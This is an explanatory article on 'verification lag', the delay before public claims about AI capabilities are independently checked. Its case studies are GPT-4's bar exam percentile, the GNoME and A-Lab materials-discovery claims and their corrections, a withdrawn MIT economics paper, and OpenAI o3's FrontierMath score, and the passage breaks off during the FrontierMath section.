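# Verification lag: how claims about AI capabilities get confirmed or refuted after the public has made up its mind

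## What verification lag is, with GPT-4's bar exam score as an example

Verification lag is the time between a public claim about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do and the first sound independent evidence that confirms or refutes it. AI companies make such claims whenever they release a new model, and most readers believe or dismiss them within days. Checking a claim can take months or years, because someone outside the company has to get access to the model, rebuild the test and interpret the result. Meanwhile, employers, investors and governments act on whatever they heard first.

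A well-known case is the bar exam score of GPT-4, a language model that the company OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. OpenAI announced in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The claim that GPT-4 passed has held up, but the top 10% figure has not, at least for any group of test takers that most readers would have had in mind. People were still repeating the figure in 2026.

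### Kinds of claim

A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can or cannot do something at a given level. Some kinds of claims are harder to check than others.

A benchmark score is the easiest capability claim to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems, and anyone with the same questions and the same model can run it again. But two honest testers can get different scores from the same system because scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and settings that a tester uses to draw performance out of a model. A human percentile compares a score with the scores of a group of people, so a checker has to verify both the score and the choice of group, and the group can be badly chosen even when the score is correct.

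A demonstration shows that a system did something at least once, but outsiders also need to know how many attempts failed first and how much a person helped. Claims about real work take longer to test, because measuring uplift (how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it) requires a trial with actual workers, and the model may be obsolete by the time the trial ends. Mathematical proofs are much faster to check. Any competent reader can go through one line by line, and if it is a formal proof, written so that a program such as Lean can verify every step, a computer does most of the checking.

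A single success refutes a claim that AI cannot do something, but a failure may only mean that the tester wrote a poor prompt or used last year's model.

### Five dates and three outcomes

For any of these claims it is possible to record five dates:

1. Announcement, when the claim becomes public.
2. Peak of attention, when the most people are reading and repeating it.
3. First independent check, when people who neither made the claim nor gain from it publish a test, re-analysis or replication.
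4. Settlement, when informed people on both sides accept the same evidence as decisive.
5. Adoption, when the people who repeat the claim switch to the corrected version.

Verification lag is the time from the first date to the third if that first check settles the matter. Otherwise, it is the time from the first date to the later check that settles it.

A claim's announcement, its verification and the adoption of the result happen at different times because different people control them. The company picks the day of the announcement, and the press covers it that day. Checkers start later and have less to work with. Companies keep changing their models under the same name, as the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan pointed out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, and sometimes outsiders cannot get the older version. Academic review adds more months. Adoption then depends on thousands of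 writers who have no particular reason to look the claim up again, and early beliefs tend to outlast their corrections.

A claim can be confirmed, refuted or overtaken. An overtaken claim was correct for the system tested but no longer describes current systems. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gives an example from early 2026, an Oxford University study in which people often got wrong health advice from chatbots. The participants had used GPT-4o and two other models of its generation, but by the time of the coverage ChatGPT was running GPT-5.2. Even if the study is entirely right about GPT-4o, it is weak evidence about the advice a patient would have got from ChatGPT that month.

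People also confuse whether a result is real with whether it supports the broad claim somebody has drawn from it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which a test can measure directly, such as arithmetic accuracy, from a construct, which it cannot, such as intelligence. A high arithmetic score is good evidence that a model will work as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. Chan thinks companies' specific statements about benchmark results are "almost always correct" but their headline claims often mislead. If so, someone who only reruns the benchmark will usually find nothing wrong.

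### The bar exam claim, from announcement to first check

The Uniform Bar Exam, used by many American states, takes 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two practical writing tasks, such as drafting a memo. A score of 270 passes in most of the states that use the exam.

OpenAI's collaborators gave GPT-4 the bar exam before the model's release. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that it got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, against 68% for the average student, and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written tasks. Its total was about 297, though OpenAI reported 298. The researchers worked carefully and published their data and answers, but this was not an independent check. One of the four, Pablo Arredondo, had co-founded Casetext, a legal technology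 company whose new AI assistant ran on GPT-4. LawNext reported this connection at the time in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023).

Judging by headlines, attention peaked almost at once. Forbes reported on the day of release that GPT-4 beat 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar. The American Bar Association's magazine, the ABA Journal, ran the headline *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. OpenAI had described its exam percentiles as conservative because it reported the lower end of each range, so a reader could reasonably conclude that GPT-4's true percentile was even higher.

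The first independent check came 65 days after the announcement, on 18 May 2023, when Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree from Harvard, posted the working paper *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. He could not find a source for the 90th percentile figure. OpenAI's report listed sources for its percentiles on other exams but not for this one, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. The closest thing to a source was a footnote in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, which mentioned a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration" that would put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile.

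Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, one for February and one for July. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and repeaters score much lower. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of 710 candidates were repeaters. OpenAI's report does not identify the February chart as its source, but this is a good inference because the number fits and the July chart gives a very different one.

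### One score, four percentiles

GPT-4's score stays at 298 throughout what follows. Only the crowd changes.

Against the February crowd, 298 is just about the 90th percentile. On the July chart, 290 points is the 59th percentile and 300 is the 70th, so 298 comes out at about the 68th. July has repeaters too, roughly 23% of candidates nationally, so Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-timers alone. No chart exists for them and he had to build the distribution. He assumed a bell curve and took the official first-timer average on the multiple-choice half, 143.8, doubling it to get 287.6 for the whole exam. For the spread he used New York's pass rate. If you know what share of candidates fall below the pass mark *x*, you know how many standard deviations *z* separate that mark from the mean *μ*, and the standard deviation is

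σ = (*x* − *μ*) / *z*

His published table implies a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4 scored 10.4 points above the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it ahead of about 62% of first-time test-takers.

The last step is to compare GPT-4 only with the first-timers who passed. About 31 of every 100 first-timers score under 270 and fail, which leaves 69. GPT-4 beat 62 of the original 100, including the 31 who failed, so it beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%.

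| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The abstract of the journal version puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among those who passed, but the results section and tables put it at the 45th. The 48th looks like a leftover from the 2023 working paper, since Martínez later changed how he estimated the spread of scores.

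In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez favored the row for first-timers, or the row for those who passed if the point is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. A simpler argument for using July rather than February is that the essay questions GPT-4 answered came from the July 2022 exam. The bottom row is the harshest, and its 15th percentile for written work is less reliable than the other figures because Martínez dropped everyone with a written score under 135, although a candidate can do badly on one half and still pass overall.

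### What was real about the result

Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score, running that half of the exam 50 times and getting 75.6%, against the original 75.7%. He also showed how much the score depends on the prompt and settings. GPT-4 got 70.9% when it was simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% with his best settings and a few worked examples in the prompt. Among July candidates, those scores are at the 70th and 95th percentiles for the multiple-choice half.

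He had more doubts about the written half. The graders were lawyers on the research team who had no official marking guide and, at first, knew the essays were written by a machine. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland, but nobody outside the state's exam board knows what marks those answers received. If the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates on that half. It would still pass, because its overall score of 298 was 28 points above the pass mark.

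Even a true 90th-percentile score would not have shown that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. The exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state, and lawyers' work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Candidates also have little reason to aim far above the pass mark. The claim that GPT-4 passed has been confirmed, and the claim that it scored in the top 10% has been refuted as readers understood it, but there was never much reason to infer legal competence from either.

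### Settlement and adoption

The best date for settlement is 30 March 2024, a year and 16 days after the announcement, when the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published the second version of Martínez's re-analysis. This date is a judgment call, because settlement strictly requires both sides to agree, and OpenAI is not on record here as agreeing. But two weeks later Katz and colleagues published their journal version, and its abstract gives the points and the pass with no percentile. The decisive evidence had been online since May 2023 with nearly the same figures, so the verification lag itself was about two months. For the other ten months, a careful reader had no easy way to know that the working paper would hold up.

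The correction reached a wider audience in April 2024. Tech Brew (2024) covered it on April 5, and the New York State Bar Association published Alexander's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (2024) on April 16. A year later, *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) used the 68th and 45th percentiles as a matter of course.

More than three years on, other sources still give the 90th percentile, so the fifth date has not arrived for everyone. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (June 2026) repeats "approximately the 90th percentile". It cautions readers about memorised questions but leaves out the comparison group. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, a page from Katz's own university, Illinois Tech, gives GPT-4's multiple-choice result as its score on the whole exam and attaches the 90th percentile to it. LLM Stats' *Uniform Bar Exam* leaderboard ranks GPT-4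 first with "a score of 0.900", which is the percentile entered as a mark. The actual mark, 298 out of 400, would be 0.745.

### Law exams in 2026

GPT-4's reported bar exam score and the later correction are both out of date as measures of AI's abilities. Later models have overtaken the 68th percentile result, so citing it in late 2026 doesn't show that AI is mediocre at bar exams.

In March 2026 the legal software company Descrybe gave 200 multistate bar questions to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini* (Descrybe, 2026) reports that each model missed between 13 and 23, so the lowest score was 88.5%. Descrybe was selling a rival product and had no reason to overstate their scores. GPT-4 had taken different questions, but 79.5% was already enough for the 95th percentile of July candidates on the multistate half of the exam,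 and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. On the LSAT, the law school admission test, GPT-4 had scored 163 out of 180. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports the first perfect score by a language model on an officially disclosed test, achieved by the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

AI models' written legal work has improved too. Maryland law professors gave GPT-4 grades between C− and B in 2023. In 2026 they graded GPT-5.5 on the same curve as their students and gave it grades from B+ to A+ (TaxProf Blog, *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, 2026). They saw no clear gain over the model they had tested a year earlier, but a gain would be hard to see with only a handful of exams and grades already near the top. At Stanford, 16 law professors compared answers to 40 contract law questions without knowing who had written them, and preferred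 the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time (Toohey, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, 2026).

Results vary much more outside American law. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), two of eight models passed on Thai bar essays, compared with 15 of 42 students. In *GPBam* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 out of 100 on German public law cases, while the median of 32 models was 30.2.

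Researchers will soon be unable to repeat the original comparison. Ten American jurisdictions switched to the new NextGen bar exam in July 2026 (NCBE, 2026), and the old exam ends in February 2028, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam*. The new exam is scored from 500 to 750, and the examiners warn against comparing its scores with the old ones.

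## AI-discovered materials: two celebrated papers and a withdrawn study, 2023 to 2025

Martínez could check GPT-4's bar exam percentile at his desk. Checking whether an AI system has discovered a new material takes more work, because someone has to make the substance, identify it and confirm that chemists didn't already know of it.

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published a list of about 380,000 predicted crystals. On the same day a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists soon disputed how many of the DeepMind and Berkeley compounds were new. A year after the two announcements, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics student at MIT, reported that researchers at a large company discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool. MIT has since disowned his paper.

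### What DeepMind and Berkeley reported

DeepMind's GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration) is a computer system that searches for inorganic crystals, the solids inside batteries, computer chips and solar panels. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy. The team then recalculated the energies of the promising ones using density functional theory (DFT), a slower and more reliable method based on quantum mechanics, and used the results to train the network for the next round. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the network picked were stable according to DFT calculations, up from less than 6% at the start.

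At Berkeley's A-Lab, robot arms mix powders, heat them in a furnace and X-ray the product, while software proposes recipes and interprets the X-rays. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials, or 71%. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed compounds, and the team cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. Together, the two papers seemed to show that AI could predict new materials and robots could then make them.

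*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), DeepMind's announcement, called the result "the discovery of 2.2 million new crystals". A day later, the headline of The Next Web's *DeepMind's AI has found more new materials in a year* (2023) put that total above what humans had discovered in centuries. Some of the early interest was in the method. GNoME, DeepMind's model, had trained on crystals with up to four elements but could still make predictions about crystals with five or six. In Axios' *An AI boost for developing new materials* (2023), Keith Butler, a materials chemist at University College London who was not involved in the work, explained why such generalization matters for discovery.

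### Stable, new and synthesised

"Stable" is the result of a calculation. A crystal is stable if it can't lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds, so the quantity to look at is

decomposition energy = energy of the crystal − energy of the best mixture of its competitors

where the competitors contain the same elements in the same overall proportions. If the difference is negative, the crystal is stable, at least at absolute zero, where these calculations take place. Chemists call the set of compounds that win this contest the convex hull.

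Whether a crystal counts as stable depends on which other compounds it is compared with. All 2.2 million of GNoME's crystals are stable compared with the compounds in earlier databases, but only 381,000 remain so when they are also compared with one another. By DeepMind's own calculation, then, about 1.8 million of the announced "new crystals" are not stable. The 381,000 are provisional too, because new discoveries can change which compounds count as stable. GNoME's crystals displaced at least 5,000 compounds that had been listed as stable, and Merchant and colleagues expect later discoveries to displace some of theirs.

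A new crystal must differ from every known compound in composition or structure, but how large the difference must be is partly a matter of convention. Chemists in different fields would disagree, for example, about whether silicon with a trace of another element is a new material.

To say they have synthesised a compound, chemists need a sample and evidence that it is the intended compound rather than a known material made from the same ingredients. They normally want a nearly pure sample before they announce a new compound. The goal set for A-Lab's software was a powder containing more than 50% of the target compound, and seven of the 41 reported successes did not meet it.

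### Why an ordered crystal can look new

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised problems with the A-Lab paper on X soon after it appeared. According to Chemistry World, Leslie Schoop of Princeton then contacted him to propose a fuller analysis. They and their colleagues posted a preprint on 8 January 2024, 40 days after the original paper, and the journal PRX Energy published the final version in March. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

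Table salt illustrates their main objection. A salt crystal is a regular grid with sodium and chlorine at alternating sites. Chemists can replace some of the sodium with potassium, which occupies the sodium sites at random. They call such a crystal disordered, although the grid is still regular, and call the whole range of sodium-potassium mixtures a solid solution.

A standard DFT calculation can't represent a crystal in which potassium fills a random quarter of certain sites, because it models a small block that repeats forever, with a particular atom at each site. The potassium therefore has to go at fixed sites, and the resulting ordered crystal usually has less symmetry than the real one. A search of known structures may find no match for it, so it looks new. But furnace heat favors random arrangements, and a calculation at absolute zero leaves out this effect. A chemist who tries to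 make the ordered crystal will often get the known disordered one.

Chemists can often distinguish the two with X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays at particular angles in a pattern of peaks, and an ordered version should produce extra peaks or peaks of different heights. In a procedure called Rietveld refinement, chemists calculate the pattern a proposed structure would produce and adjust the model until it fits the measurement. Different structures can give the same pattern, so a good fit does not prove the structure is right. Chemists also have to check whether known compounds that could have formed from the same ingredients fit the pattern.

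One of the disputed compounds is a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, which A-Lab's team obtained after regrinding and reheating a failed sample by hand. The predicted ordered crystal should produce a peak at about 21.1 degrees, and the measured pattern has no such peak. Ordinary magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, however, mix in any proportion, and the width of the repeating unit shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab crystal measured 4.203. If it is a simple mixture, nickel's share of the metal atoms should be

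(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

or about one in four, which is what the recipe contained. Chemists have studied these mixtures for many years.

Leeman and colleagues went through the 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to identify the compound | 18 |
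| The structure in the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, though a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

Five of the compounds are ordered versions of lead-antimony oxides that chemists described in the 1980s. They are related to Naples Yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

The critics' data was imperfect because they had to reconstruct the X-ray patterns from published graphs, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. X-rays also can't settle every case. Tin and antimony have such similar numbers of electrons that the ordered and disordered versions of one compound containing them produce almost identical patterns. For compounds like that, the critique shows only that A-Lab hadn't proved it made something new. That still undermines a claim of discovery, because whoever announces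 a discovery has to prove it.

### Berkeley's reply and Nature's correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab project, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He said he had "no doubt" that a human could do a better refinement, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the fits looked amateurish, but it doesn't address the compounds the software misidentified, because an autonomous laboratory is supposed to identify what it has made.

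The formal correction came on 19 January 2026, nearly 26 months after publication. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Author Correction* that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". It is hard to see how a reader could have taken "novel materials" in the original title that way. The paper is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and it acknowledges earlier experimental reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of its targets.

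The A-Lab team also refitted all the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. The team dropped one compound that was in the training data by mistake and reclassified four as inconclusive, which leaves 36 successes out of 57, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined.) The team says the pattern for each success can be explained only if the target is present, though often alongside large amounts of by-products. They count a disordered version of the target as a success, which removes much of the conflict with their critics. A-Lab often made a material with the right composition and basic structure, but it was usually not a discovery.

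The novelty claim has been refuted, but a weaker form of the claim that robots and software can plan and carry out this kind of synthesis still stands. Leeman and colleagues had themselves called many aspects of the work impressive. The evidence against novelty was public after 40 days, but the journal's own version was not corrected until 19 January 2026. Nine days earlier, a review called *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials* was still crediting A-Lab with 41 novel compounds and a 71% success rate. A summary line under the corrected paper's abstract still gives the old count of 41.

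### How new and how useful GNoME's list is

GNoME's list is too long to check by hand. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, read the first 250 entries of a smaller public selection and drew ten at random from the full database of 384,870. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), they reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once.

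Cheetham and Seshadri could match all ten random entries to structures already on record, usually more symmetrical ones. The sample is small but informative, because if fewer than 74% of the entries had a known structure, all ten would match less than 5% of the time. A compound with a known structure can still be new. One entry combines gallium, niobium and osmium in a new composition, and Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that GNoME had found it. They also point out that entirely new structure types are rare in inorganic chemistry. Merchant and colleagues had counted more than 45,500 new ones, which is hard to reconcile with the random sample unless many of them are artificial orderings of known structures.

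Better evidence comes from the symmetry of the crystals across the whole list. The four most common symmetry groups in GNoME's database all lack a center of symmetry, and together account for about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common groups in the standard database of known inorganic crystals, only one lacks a center, and it accounts for 1% of structures. Cheetham and Seshadri think the main reason for the gap is the same false ordering that affected A-Lab's targets. GNoME's entries often assign separate sites to rare-earth metals so similar that they would almost certainly mix at random across those sites.

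There are also doubts about how useful the listed materials are. The list includes 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium, for example, yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 compounds contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, so about 11% of the list is radioactive. Merchant and colleagues also identified 528 promising lithium conductors, which could in principle be used in solid-state batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri objected that the ones discussed in the paper contain elements that usually make a conductor break down at battery voltages.

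Good evidence also supports GNoME's predictions. Other researchers had independently made 736 of its predicted structures. Its list also contained 2,202 of the 3,182 compositions that others had added to the Materials Project since DeepMind copied the database in March 2021, and 91% of those matches had the right structure. Cheetham and Seshadri accept that the approach is sound and that the overall compositions are credible, but they reject DeepMind's description of the list as a tenfold expansion of the stable materials known to humanity. In their view, it is a list of proposed compounds, and a compound becomes a material only when it has shown some use.

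### The Toner-Rodgers paper

Toner-Rodgers's paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described 1,018 scientists who looked for new materials at an unnamed American company. They had received an AI tool that generated recipes for compounds with the properties they requested. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with the tool found 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations. It also reported that most of the benefit went to the scientists who were already most successful, and that many of the scientists disliked the tool.

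The paper made a claim about uplift in real work, on which good evidence was scarce. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", according to a later Futurism article. His colleague David Autor championed it too. The results went against Acemoglu's doubt that AI would do much for productivity and Autor's hope that it would narrow the gap between strong and weak workers, so neither was simply welcoming a result he wanted.

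*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Dugan and Lahart, describes how the paper was discredited. On 5 January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Acemoglu and Autor to question the paper's integrity. The tool seemed to him too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He also knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 31 January Corning filed a complaint over the web address corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. MIT began a confidential review in early February.

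On 16 May 2025, less than six months after the preprint appeared, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) declared "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked the preprint server arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. Privacy rules prevented MIT from releasing the details of its review. A blog post published the same day, The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, described a warning sign that an outsider could have noticed. The scientists described in the paper were spread fairly evenly over fields as far apart as metal alloys and biomaterials, and hardly any real company does large amounts of research on all of them.

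Dugan and Lahart later found that an April 2024 draft put the scientists in 421 teams, while a September draft put them in 221. Both 3M and Corning denied running the experiment or sharing data. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and that he had only faked the agreement to use them after the company wanted to pull out. Dugan and Lahart concluded that he appeared to have invented the entire study.

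By then the paper had reached policymakers. A witness cited it in testimony to Congress in the month it came out, and Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report of 27 March 2025 that referred to it. On 1 April Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, cited it in her speech *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde 2025) as one of three studies in which high performers gained the most, and went on to predict more inequality in the labor market. Her argument has other support, but this was the only study of scientists behind it. The speech on the bank's website has no note about the withdrawal.

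These are individual examples, not a full count. The Congressional Research Service and Lagarde both relied on the paper seven or eight weeks after MIT had started its review, when only a few people knew there was a problem. Acemoglu and Autor said they went public because the paper was influencing projections about AI and science.

The A-Lab dispute was a good-faith disagreement about interpretation. The team had published its X-ray patterns, so chemists in London and Princeton could refit them and say which compounds they doubted and why, and much of the work remained usable. Toner-Rodgers's company was anonymous and its data were confidential, so nobody could rerun the analysis, and the doubts came from people who knew the industry. The 44% figure can't be corrected, even by adjusting it downward. The paper's withdrawal isn't evidence that AI fails to help scientists either, so anyone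 who changed their expectations because of the paper should return to their earlier ones.

### What AI had achieved in materials by 2026

*From prediction to realization*, a review of the field, reports that AI has identified millions of stable structures, of which chemists have so far made several hundred. It calls this gap the central challenge.

Self-driving laboratories have had clearer success when their goal is something they can measure directly. In June 2026, NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* announced a system that searches hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions on its own for faster and more selective ways to make industrial chemicals. Anker, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns*, set their robotic laboratory the goal of making nanoparticles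 that scatter X-rays in a pattern chosen beforehand. Their laboratory can compare the measured pattern directly with its target, whereas A-Lab's software had to infer from an X-ray pattern which compound it had made.

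## OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath score, December 2024 to 2026

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems on which a program marks each answer right or wrong. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Four months later, outsiders tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. Critics took the gap as a sign of hype, but by September 2026 the best AI score was 94%.

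### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The core set has 300 problems in three tiers of difficulty, and Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems in 2025.

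A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits its answer, which is often a whole number or an exact formula. Only the answer is graded, so scoring is quick and objective, but a model can earn the point without proving anything. For example, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the Tier 4 problems, found the models' solutions valid but noticed that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

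A mathematician who later wrote Tier 4 problems recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that when FrontierMath launched, people expected it to remain difficult for AI for years and thought scores would stay under 5%.

### From the announcement to the retest

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024, with a chart that showed the model's FrontierMath score as a two-part bar. The dark part, for runs with little computing power, ended at or below 10%, and the light part, for runs with far more, reached 25%. Most people remembered the 25%, but outsiders couldn't yet check either figure because OpenAI was offering early access only for safety testing, according to live notes by the programmer Simon Willison.

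Shortly before the livestream, Epoch had updated its paper to say that OpenAI supported the benchmark, but it did not say what OpenAI got in return. The terms came out in January 2025, after a forum post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the solutions. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known any of this.

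Meyer (2025) covered the backlash for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on the forum that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch also admitted that the contract would have let it tell contributors that some AI company was paying. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the promise was only verbal.

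OpenAI released o3 in mid-April 2025. Epoch published its own result on 18 April, 119 days after the announcement. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that result as close to 10%. Epoch needed only days to run the test, so nearly all of the verification lag was spent waiting for OpenAI to release a model that outsiders could test.

### Where the other 15 points could have gone

Epoch said the gap might exist because OpenAI used a different set of problems, more computing power, or a better scaffold (the software that runs the model and gives it tools). OpenAI had also changed the model.

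The choice of problems can explain only part of the gap, unless one makes extreme assumptions. Epoch tested o3 on 290 problems, while OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180. A quarter of 180 is 45. Suppose that the later set included all the earlier problems, and that o3 solved the same 45 but none of the new ones. Its score would then have been

45 / 290 ≈ 15.5%

which is still well above 10%. Epoch had also set aside ten problems to publish as examples. If all ten came from the earlier set and o3 had solved every one, the score would drop to 35 out of 290, or 12%. So the change of problems could account for most of the gap only if nearly everything had gone against o3.

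There is better evidence that the model had changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, tested both the December preview and the released o3. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76% with limited computing and 88% with much more, while the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and other uses. But the drop on ARC-AGI may exaggerate the drop on mathematics, because OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI dataset in the preview's training and said it had not directly trained the released model on it.

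The difference in computing could explain the whole gap. OpenAI's own chart shows that the preview scored no more than 10% on FrontierMath when it had little computing, which is about what the released o3 scored in Epoch's test. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* interprets the low-compute mode as six attempts per problem and the high-compute mode as a thousand. Epoch limited how much text a model could process on each problem to a tenth of what it has allowed since November 2025, when it raised the limit because models kept running out. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that users of the released o3 could not get as much computing as the preview had used.

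Some people doubted that extra computing could matter so much. They had already seen a similar gap for o3-mini, a smaller model that scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post, argues that OpenAI's methods would probably not have helped much with the ninth-grade competition problems its author had tried, on which the models seemed to go in circles. But Epoch had the written reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run, which was extremely long and showed that the model often caught its own mistakes and backtracked until it found an approach that worked. Extra computing seems to have produced better mathematics, at least in that run.

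Nobody outside OpenAI has run the preview on FrontierMath, so it isn't possible to say how many of the 15 points came from each cause. The retest refuted the idea that customers would get a model that scores 25% under ordinary conditions. It didn't show that OpenAI had invented or inflated the December result, which no independent test has confirmed.

If o3 had simply memorised the answers in OpenAI's copy, 25% would be a strangely low score, though subtler kinds of leakage are harder to exclude. Epoch later checked for leakage in a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro. On Tier 4, the model solved 5 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 whose solutions Epoch had withheld (50%). A model trained on the solutions OpenAI had should have done better on the first group. This result doesn't rule out leakage in o3, an earlier model, but it makes cheating a less likely explanation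 for later scores.

### Marcus's case against OpenAI

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, made the most forceful case against OpenAI. In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, he complained that OpenAI had privileged access to FrontierMath and didn't acknowledge it. He also pointed to the o3-mini gap and to current models' poor results on fresh problems from the USA Math Olympiad. He was angriest about ARC-AGI, where the released o3 could not match the preview's score. ARC Prize had spent more than $50,000 trying to run the model at its highest setting, and fewer than half of the tasks returned any result. Marcus said he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

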